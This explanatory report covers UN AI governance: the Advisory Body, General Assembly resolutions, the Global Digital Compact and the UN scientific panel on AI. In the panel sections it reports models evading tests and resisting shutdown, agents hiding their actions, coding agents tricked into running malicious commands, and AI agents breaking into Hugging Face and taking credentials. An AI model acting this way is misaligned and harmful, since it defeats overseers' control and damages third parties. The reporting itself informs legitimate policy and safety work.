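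- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first global AI safety summit (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024)

Of the 193 states, 75 had joined at least one initiative, and seven had joined all seven. The 118 that had joined none included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in the UN's Eastern European group. All 29 states in its Western group had joined at least one.

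The Advisory Body counted a country as a party only if its government had endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. It left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, such as the UNESCO recommendation and the Assembly's resolutions of 2024. If it had included the Assembly's resolutions, the count of 118 would have fallen to zero, because the Assembly adopted them without a vote.

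The number of countries that joined all seven initiatives depends on which initiatives were chosen. One of the seven is a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The count of 118 countries that joined none depends less on the choice. It would be the same without the G7 statement, because every G7 country had also joined the others.

The count does not show why a country was absent. The OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's convention are open to more countries, so some governments may have had no interest, or no staff to follow the subject. Others chose to stay out, as Brazil, China and Ireland did when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later. The Advisory Body answered that open membership might not bring countries in quickly or widely enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

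The number of initiatives a country has joined also doesn't measure its influence. China had joined only two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, but it had much more effect on the course of AI than most countries that had joined five or six. A small state can endorse a declaration without having shaped its text. The count therefore supports the complaint that most developing countries had no part in richer countries' discussions of AI, but it doesn't show that a forum including every country would write better rules.

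The number is also old, and the Advisory Body expected its survey of the field to go out of date within months. Since then, India has hosted a global AI summit, China has found signatories for its own AI organisation, and the UN has opened the Global Dialogue.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body decided against recommending an international AI agency, a possibility its terms of reference had raised. It found that nobody had yet made the case for an organisation with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new institution. It also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Respondents to the interim report had also pointed out that states would need to accept treaty obligations before an agency could check compliance.

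The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States in its system accept inspections and promise not to turn nuclear technology into weapons, in return for help with its peaceful uses. The Advisory Body thought the comparison had clear limits. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and governments control much of what is needed to produce it, while AI has a vast range of uses and companies own many of the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, but the Advisory Body expected weapons made with AI to be neither.

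It preferred some looser models. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another's laws, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. International aviation rules work partly because a country can refuse access to its market. Both examples suggest that enforcement can work without inspectors, but only if countries with large markets are willing to penalize noncompliance.

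The Advisory Body left open whether a stronger institution was needed, but it named several developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and check that states were keeping their promises.

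These conditions are hard to apply because none has a defined measure and member states would decide whether to begin negotiations. The condition about control is also easier to meet than it appears, because it requires only the prospect of losing control. The Advisory Body cited a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and heads of leading companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could have argued on the day of publication that this condition was already met.

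The Advisory Body recognised that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. It suggested that experts on the scientific panel watch for threats, and that states use the policy dialogue to share information about serious incidents. But the Assembly later gave the panel a mandate to assess evidence without recommending policy, so its experts can warn governments that a system is becoming uncontrollable but cannot propose an agency to deal with it.

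### Objections to the body's work

An obvious objection is that some members worked for companies that develop AI. Besides Manyika of Google, they included Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, and Mira Murati, who was then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The final report's list of members doesn't give their employers. The Advisory Body replied that everyone served in a personal capacity. It also described the report as a majority consensus and said no member had to endorse every point. This protects dissenters, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

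In its final report, the Advisory Body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified", and it criticised companies that describe their models as open while disclosing little about them. But none of the report's seven recommendations would bind a company. The members from industry may have contributed to this, but governments' reluctance to create a strong institution is enough to explain it.

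The role of Gill's office has received less attention. It provided the secretariat for a committee that later recommended an AI office within the UN Secretariat, and ODET, which grew out of Gill's office, now does much of the work proposed for that AI office. The people who served the committee therefore had an interest in what it recommended. The recommendation may still have been right, since UN agencies were plainly working on AI without a common plan.

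The pace of the work can also be criticised. The secretariat's survey on the benefits of AI closed on 21 August 2024, four weeks before the final report came out, which left little time to analyse the responses or use them in the recommendations. The United Nations presents the speed as a strength that let the body keep up with the technology. The speed was also politically useful, because states were due to adopt the Global Digital Compact that September and a more careful report a year later would have missed the negotiations.

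The report is also broad, covering farming data, technical standards, human rights and uncontrollable AI. The Advisory Body admitted that it had hesitated between what was feasible and what was ambitious, and had "resolved to do both". This breadth gave most governments something to support. But the body did not rank its proposals, so states could adopt the inexpensive ones and postpone the fund without openly rejecting its advice.

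### After Guterres

In early December 2026, weeks before the end of Guterres's term, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor to recommend to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* describes the public part of the process, in which candidates publish a vision statement and answer questions from member states. The Council deliberates in private, and any permanent member can block a candidate.

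The Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without agreeing on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour but had 4 against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had 8 in favour and 5 against, one of them from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had more votes against than for.

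The Charter does not provide for a failure to agree on a new Secretary-General, as Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* Some diplomats expect that an under-secretary-general would then act as caretaker, ABC News reports.

The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and ODET do not depend on who becomes Secretary-General, because all three are based on General Assembly resolutions. But the initiative behind them could be lost. A new Secretary-General normally chooses a new senior team, so Gill may not stay. Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight less than two months before the end of his term. A successor could drop the idea, and a caretaker would have little standing to press governments on it.

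The candidates for Secretary-General have made only vague promises on AI. At their public sessions in August, Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness the opportunities of AI, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Being vague is sensible campaigning, because the winner has to be acceptable to both the United States and China.

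## What the General Assembly and the Global Digital Compact have agreed on AI

UN member states adopted four main General Assembly texts on civilian AI without a vote between March 2024 and August 2025. They divided over a fifth in committee in November 2026. In these texts, states gave UN staff and experts fairly exact instructions. They asked much less of governments and companies, and rarely in terms that would let an outsider check whether they had complied.

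### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The strongest sentence in the American-led resolution of March 2024, 78/265, calls on governments and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their rights, Global Issues reports. The Assembly appointed nobody to decide which systems qualify, so a government that tracks its critics with face recognition could join the consensus and say that its system complies.

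In softer language, the Assembly also urged governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the media to develop and support ways of governing AI, and asked for help for developing countries with access and digital literacy. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, hoped the negotiations would become a model for talks on military AI. Klare notes that the United States supported a resolution on military AI later in 2024 but turned against such resolutions the next year.

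The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" had already appeared in American policy, in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Assembly explained the phrase in its resolution with further adjectives, including human-centric, reliable, explainable and ethical, but set no test for any of them.

China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. It deals with capacity-building, and it also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which China can read as a criticism of American limits on the sale of advanced chips. The United States co-sponsored the resolution and kept the limits. Both governments could support the text because its wording was general enough for each to claim that it already complied.

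### The Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, whose fifth objective is about AI. Comparing the adopted text with the first draft of 1 April (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) shows how much states changed in less than six months.

At the start of the adopted objective, states agree in general terms that AI governance should be balanced, inclusive and based on risk, that all countries should have a voice in it, and that different countries' approaches should be compatible. They also promise to govern AI in the public interest, support a diversity of cultures and languages, and address possible damage to jobs and the environment, but they set no deadlines or ways to measure progress on these promises.

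In the first draft of the Compact, states would have recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance, but in the adopted text they recognised only "an important role". Governments that want the UN to make the rules have since tried to restore the word "central".

States then set out four aims: to promote scientific understanding, make national approaches compatible, build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. They decided to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to pursue the first two aims.

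The Dialogue changed considerably during negotiations. The first draft provided for a yearly meeting of experts from civil society, universities, industry and government AI safety institutes to promote safety standards developed through the AI safety summits. The next version turned the meeting into an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. States finally agreed on a dialogue among governments and "all relevant stakeholders", held on the margins of existing UN meetings, without naming the safety institutes as participants.

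In the last paragraphs, states call on standards bodies to work together and promise partnerships to give developing countries better access to training, data and computing power. The first draft would also have asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI, financed by voluntary contributions, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The adopted Compact only asks the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. States also dropped a plan to review the Compact every two years and agreed on a single review, at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

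One of the Global Digital Compact's few specific requests to AI developers is in the part on false information, not in the AI objective. The first draft called on companies to reduce the risks of AI-generated deception, for example by identifying and watermarking AI-made material. States kept this request and added a call for safeguards in model training, but they did not ask anyone to check whether companies comply.

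ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, made a similar complaint about the whole first draft. It said the draft contained "exhortations" to states and created new non-governmental bodies such as the panel, but had no mechanism to hold states accountable for their digital conduct. The criticism is fair, and states addressed only the less important half of it. They brought the panel "within the United Nations", which gave governments more say over it, but added no means of enforcing their own promises.

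The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which Russia tried to amend on 22 September 2024, the day it was adopted. The amendment stated that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

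The amendment largely repeated Article 2(7) of the Charter, so it would have changed little in law. African governments probably opposed it because they wanted to keep parts of the text that any late change could have led other states to reopen.

The Compact no longer has the support of every member state. In a Second Committee meeting in November 2025, Argentina recalled that it had withdrawn from the Pact and its annexes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee*. The Pact is not a treaty, so the withdrawal did not release Argentina from any legal obligation.

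### The panel's mandate, from first draft to resolution

The Compact left the details of the panel and the Dialogue to a later resolution. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. They consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and other groups on 18 February, according to the United Nations (2025). Drafts followed from March to August, and the wording of the panel's mandate changed at nearly every stage.

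| Text | What the panel would produce | Who would choose the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, first draft (1 April 2024) | Reports every six months, early warnings when necessary, common definitions and methods of assessment | Left for later |
| Compact, as adopted (22 September 2024) | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity, with no timetable | Left for later, but with balanced geographic representation |
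| Resolution, zero draft (19 March 2025) | Timely outputs, including one annual report | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers |
| First revision (15 May 2025) | Timely assessments, including one annual summary report | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General |
| Second revision (4 June 2025) | One annual "non-prescriptive" report, with thematic briefs | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
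| Third revision (24 June 2025) | The same, now "evidence-based" | The same, with no more than two experts of one nationality |
| Fourth revision (17 July 2025) | The same | The same, with no more than two experts of one affiliation |
| Resolution 79/325 (26 August 2025) | The same | The same, with no more than two experts of one nationality or affiliation |

The early warnings were cut first, before the Compact was final. The zero draft of the resolution restored some urgency. It included a clause on assessments of "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" through outputs that would keep up with rapid advances (International Chamber of Commerce [ICC], 2025). The panel would also identify biases in models and gaps in countries' capacity. The first revision no longer included the word "capabilities".

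A smaller change limited the panel more. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* summarises the first revision as providing for timely assessments "including" one annual report, which made the annual report a minimum. The UN General Assembly's second revision changed the assessments to work "which amounts to" one annual report, making the report close to a maximum, and that wording remained in the resolution. The panel may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", which gives it some room to respond to a sudden development, but the clause treats the briefs as part of the annual report.

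States also confined the panel to "synthesizing and analyzing existing research". It has no mandate to test models itself, so it depends on what companies and other researchers publish. The second revision also added the word "non-prescriptive". That restriction is less unusual, because the UN's climate panel describes its reports in almost the same way.

Other wording became firmer, mostly on the experts' independence. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the third required it. The third revision also dropped the description of these conflicts as "actual, potential and perceived", which made the duty slightly vaguer. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that this revision also barred UN employees from the panel and let the panel set up working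 groups and consult outside experts.

The UN General Assembly's fourth revision dropped the limit on nationality, but the adopted text restored it. The limit matters most for the United States and China, which have far more qualified candidates than any other country and can now fill at most four of the 40 seats between them. The adopted text also favours governments' nominees. Earlier drafts provided for due consideration of "nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations", while the resolution provides for it only for nominations from member states.

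The largest proposal dropped from the draft resolution was a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, questioned the panel and elected half of the committee that chose the panel's members. It would have been the UN's first permanent body of governments devoted to AI. The proposal appeared in the first revision, but the second revision, three weeks later, removed both the Plenary and the appointment committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Instead, the panel's co-chairs report to the full Assembly up to twice a year.

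Civil society groups noticed the loss of detail. Two weeks after the second revision, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the two bodies might not deliver the transparent, effective and human rights-based governance they promised. A requirement to disclose interests, added a week later, partly addressed that concern.

### What the Dialogue may decide

Negotiators had more trouble agreeing on what the Dialogue should lead to. The May 2025 draft provided for a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt. In early June negotiators replaced this with a "substantive chapter" in the review of the Compact, and in late June with a separate resolution to be ready before the review. In July they returned to a declaration, but one that companies and other groups could endorse too.

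The adopted text contains none of these. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities, as one input to the Compact review. The July version used the word "negotiations" instead. The change matters to diplomats because negotiations normally end in a text that governments have to defend line by line, while consultations can end in a summary.

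States also weakened the promise of staff. The zero draft named ODET, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO as sources of support, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In June, states removed the names and asked the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources and mandates". They invited governments, companies and foundations to cover the rest with voluntary contributions, which the recipients must make public.

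The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft, according to the UN General Assembly's library record, so no single government or bloc appeared as its sponsor. Guterres's spokesman called the result "a significant step forward" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Although the Assembly had agreed to create the panel, Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointment of its members the following February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

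### The Second Committee divides

By then, the Assembly's economic and financial committee was no longer unanimous on digital texts. In November 2025 it approved its resolution on information and communications technologies for development by 174 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against and Israel abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

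The American vote is weak evidence that the United States objected to the text's digital content. It had announced that it would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions that year, and it also voted against texts on commodities and consumer product safety. It was still nearly alone in its opposition at that point.

A year later, opposition to Russia's draft on AI governance was much wider. Kommersant reports that the draft has 13 paragraphs and that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Its stated purpose was to take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and to confirm governments' support for both. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI also reports provisions on technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the digital divide. The draft has a sentence on respect for human rights throughout the life of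 an AI system, and excludes military uses.

The draft also affirms the UN's "central coordinating role" in the global discussion of AI. States had dropped similar wording from the Compact two years earlier.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most disputed provisions during the talks. The changes evidently did not satisfy the governments that had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology.

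The opponents gave several reasons, which EconoTimes reports:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also said that the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
- The United Kingdom said that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.
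- Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Mexico voted in favour but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which had helped lead the Compact negotiations, abstained over funding for poorer countries' participation.

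The EU's point about timing has a basis in resolution 79/325, in which governments had agreed to look for common understandings through the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue. Russia asked them to endorse a list of priorities before that work began. The British argument is weaker, since any government can break a consensus by asking for a vote and then cite the vote as proof that there was no consensus. Chumakov replied that Russia had not meant to split the consensus. In his view, some governments did not want a text that gave priority to help for developing countries and expressed concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states.

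Voting patterns in the committee only partly support him. Around the same time, it approved a text on trade and development, another subject on which rich and poor countries disagree, by 134 votes to 3. Russia's draft received 55 fewer votes in favour. In 2025 even the Group of 77's text against unilateral economic coercion, which the United States and the United Kingdom opposed, passed by 123 to 15. Many developing countries that usually support such texts must therefore have opposed the AI draft, abstained or stayed away. Some may have shared the procedural objections or Zambia's worry about money, and others may not have wanted to side with Russia against countries that supply their technology.

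The UN's list of how each state voted will show which states they were and whether 47 or 42 abstained. The 2025 list was dated 9 December. The same 193 states sit in the committee and the plenary, so the draft will probably pass in the plenary too.

### Whether the texts matter

These resolutions can seem empty because a state could ignore all four adopted texts without breaking a legal duty, and most states could probably say truthfully that they had complied. In 79/325, the Assembly used firm verbs for the UN's own machinery: it "requests" the Secretary-General to find candidates, "requires" them to disclose their interests and "decides" to hold the Dialogue every year. It only encouraged governments and companies.

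Governments have reason to fight over single words, because diplomats reuse phrases that other states have already accepted in adopted texts. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" went from President Biden's executive order into the resolution of March 2024, then into the Compact and the agenda of the Global Dialogue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the phrase stayed in the UN's texts. "Digital sovereignty" could spread in the same way if the plenary adopts Russia's draft, although the 57 states that opposed it could answer that they never agreed to the term. Shared vocabulary affects what diplomats can ask for next, but its effect on how anyone builds or uses an AI system is much harder to find.

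The panel and the Dialogue are a more solid result, because states agreed on their size, composition and tasks in enough detail for the Secretariat to set them up. The negotiations also produced specific rules on conflicts of interest. To reach agreement, states accepted a narrower mandate than the one in the Compact's first draft, and they narrowed it most where the panel might have issued warnings at short notice.

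The argument that such texts commit money is the weakest. The Assembly can bind members through the budget, but it has used that power very little for AI. It replaced the proposed fund with a request for options, refused the ten posts Guterres wanted for ODET, and left the panel and the Dialogue to run on existing resources and donations.

States also kept the option of ending both bodies. The adopted resolution says the Assembly "may" consider and decide on their continuation during the Compact review, whereas an early draft said it "shall" review them. The resolution has no expiry date, so the most likely reading is that both bodies continue unless the Assembly decides otherwise. The current experts' three-year terms end in early 2029, and the United States has already shown that it will ask for a vote on who replaces them.

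## The UN scientific panel on AI and whether it is independent

Governments appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but they do not write or approve its findings. Rival governments are likely to accept the same evidence only if the experts are independent of governments, of the companies whose products they assess, and of the UN. The panel's first two publications suggest it is fairly safe from government editing. It has disclosed much less about its members' interests, the terms its donors set, and how it settles disagreements.

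### Mandate and members

The 40 experts serve unpaid and in a personal capacity until February 2029. They review existing research on civilian AI, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they can inform decisions but not recommend them. This rule is hard to follow. In its first report, the panel urged governments to act, without specifying how, when it called AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) "a step change that demands action".

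The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries during a five-week open call in 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The *Open Call for Candidates* listed expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance as the criteria. Guterres then put a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two experts each from China, Germany and the United States. The members elected Yoshua Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

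Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. But the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it did not say when a member with a conflict should step aside. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

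Conflicts of interest came up on the day of the appointments in February 2026. Ukraine abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The United States voted against the appointments, and its delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, according to an Associated Press story carried by Salem Interactive Media.

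The United Kingdom supported the appointments but asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The Assembly had not set these procedures. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. It did not explain how many members had to agree to include a finding, or identify any findings on which they disagreed.

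The panel arranged its findings in seven domains. The table gives one finding from each, with a limit that the panel noted.

| Domain | Finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months | Models may have memorised answers to public tests, and many tests are now too easy to tell the best models apart |
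| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils, an ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48 per cent, and one that gave guided hints by 127 per cent | Pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later assessment |
| Economy | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others | Danish data show almost no effect, and forecasts for the whole economy differ enormously |
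| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts | Companies have no standard way to report AI's use of energy and water |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones | Researchers know little about how individual conversations add up to effects on a society |
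| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised fakes | Studies capture moments and single cases, not the effects of years of use |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist | Few of them come with any measure of whether they work |

The panel found the clearest gains in tools built for one task and used where staff could act on the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from preventable blindness because clinics were already in place to treat them.

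The panel's main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and in laboratory settings some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

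This leaves governments with what the panel, citing the International AI Safety Report, called an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence and risk intervening too late. The dilemma is most serious when the harm is irreversible. Waiting a year for better studies is less risky for a rule on chatbots in schools, because a government can correct a bad one.

The panel can describe this dilemma but do little to resolve it, because it cannot run its own tests. The United Nations calls it an "early-warning system", although states cut early warnings from its mandate in 2024. Its figures also go out of date quickly. In July the panel wrote that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November METR, the research group whose measurements the panel had used, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

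The panel acknowledged other gaps. It could not say whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across an economy. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It also called for more research on the supply chain, from mining to the workers who label data.

Some details show how quickly the panel worked. The panel wrote in its summary that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the report limits the claim to the United States and uses 1940 as the starting year. The panel also wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", a figure that appears to come from the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which measured something much narrower. Neither error affects a main conclusion, but a longer review might have caught both.

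### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Scientific American reports that the agents accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

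On 21 September, the panel published its first thematic brief, which was about this incident. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

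The panel's immediate lesson about security was that people had overlooked basic precautions and that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. It was more worried about training, because current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards that work today may therefore fail against agents that can understand and plan around them.

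The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the lack of a firm prediction as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This is reasonable, because one breach shows that such a failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it will. The panel made a stronger claim when it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single breach with limited damage cannot establish that, so the claim depends on the wider research the panel reviewed.

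It also suggested that AI safety may now be a matter of collective security as well as of how companies run themselves, because a local failure could spread to other organisations and countries. In this case, a test run by one company had already harmed another. At the UN, "collective security" usually refers to the system in which states respond together to threats to peace, with the Security Council in the lead. Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

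Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in a model. They questioned why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief and feared that its approach would sideline corporate liability, an existing legal tool.

They are right about the emphasis, since the panel called the problem with training the "more insidious and grave concern". But the panel did mention the neglected precautions and pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as practices to adapt. In July it had written that liability rules need to account for who controls an agent. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be responsible for a breach if it trained an agent whose behaviour it could not predict and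 then failed to contain it.

### Independence from companies, governments and the UN

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They did not accuse any member of bias. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so she did not oppose the idea.

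The best evidence for doubting the panel's independence concerns its funding and its members' interests. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It did not disclose the amounts or conditions of the donations, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

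Tucker and colleagues want full publication, a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw, and pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular product. Publishing members' interests would be easy, because they already have to declare them. The Assembly also asked for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of donors without the amounts they gave barely meets that standard.

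The critics also wanted the panel to show its disagreements, explain how it reaches conclusions and publish records of its deliberations. Britain had made much the same request in February. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something as contested as loss of control, and governments would learn more from their arguments than from a compromise sentence.

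Other parts of the critique are weaker. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel warned against developers' assessments of their own systems and then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. But much of the panel's data on capabilities came from Epoch AI and METR, which do not build frontier models. The complaint applies better to the panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find software flaws, because that account drew heavily on Anthropic's own publications.

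They also thought that the panel overemphasized catastrophic risk and gave existing laws too little credit. But the panel wrote at length in its report about languages, children, discrimination and surveillance, and stated that "most instruments needed already exist". However, it did not explain how it chose its priorities, so readers cannot tell whether those priorities reflect the evidence or the interests of its best-known members.

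The critics asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The United Nations had already stated in its FAQ that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel repeated this in September. The Assembly's resolution also gives governments no right to approve the panel's texts. They can still influence the panel through appointments, donations and the decision on whether to continue it. Oweke writes that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence.

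The panel's independence from the UN is less clear. According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the secretariat to ODET and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from other agencies. Nine officials from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. As a safeguard, the secretariat does not direct the science, and the editors, who come from the United Nations University, answer to the panel on substance.

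Even so, the panel wrote that it starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks of this scale. It also called a UN platform for talks with AI developers a "promising option" and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed AI fund may help. These are political judgements, and governments dispute the first. The members may sincerely hold them, but such judgements make it easy for the United States to argue that the panel favours the institution it belongs to.

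### The argument about the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a bias in the wording of the panel's report. The panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD had referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design, but it dropped both references in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design, but the panel left out both design and objectives.

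Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere", a technology without makers. He objects, for example, to the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He says companies trained this habit into their models and released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. He objects similarly to the claim that models lie. He also accuses the panel of neglecting the people who label data and of treating copyright mainly as an obstacle. He argues that warnings of existential risk even help advertise the industry's products.

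The wording matters because governments without their own experts may copy it into law. A statute that describes what a system does, without naming who built or deployed it, leaves courts to work out who should pay for the harm. Salvaggio points to climate science as a better model because climate scientists routinely attribute warming to human activity.

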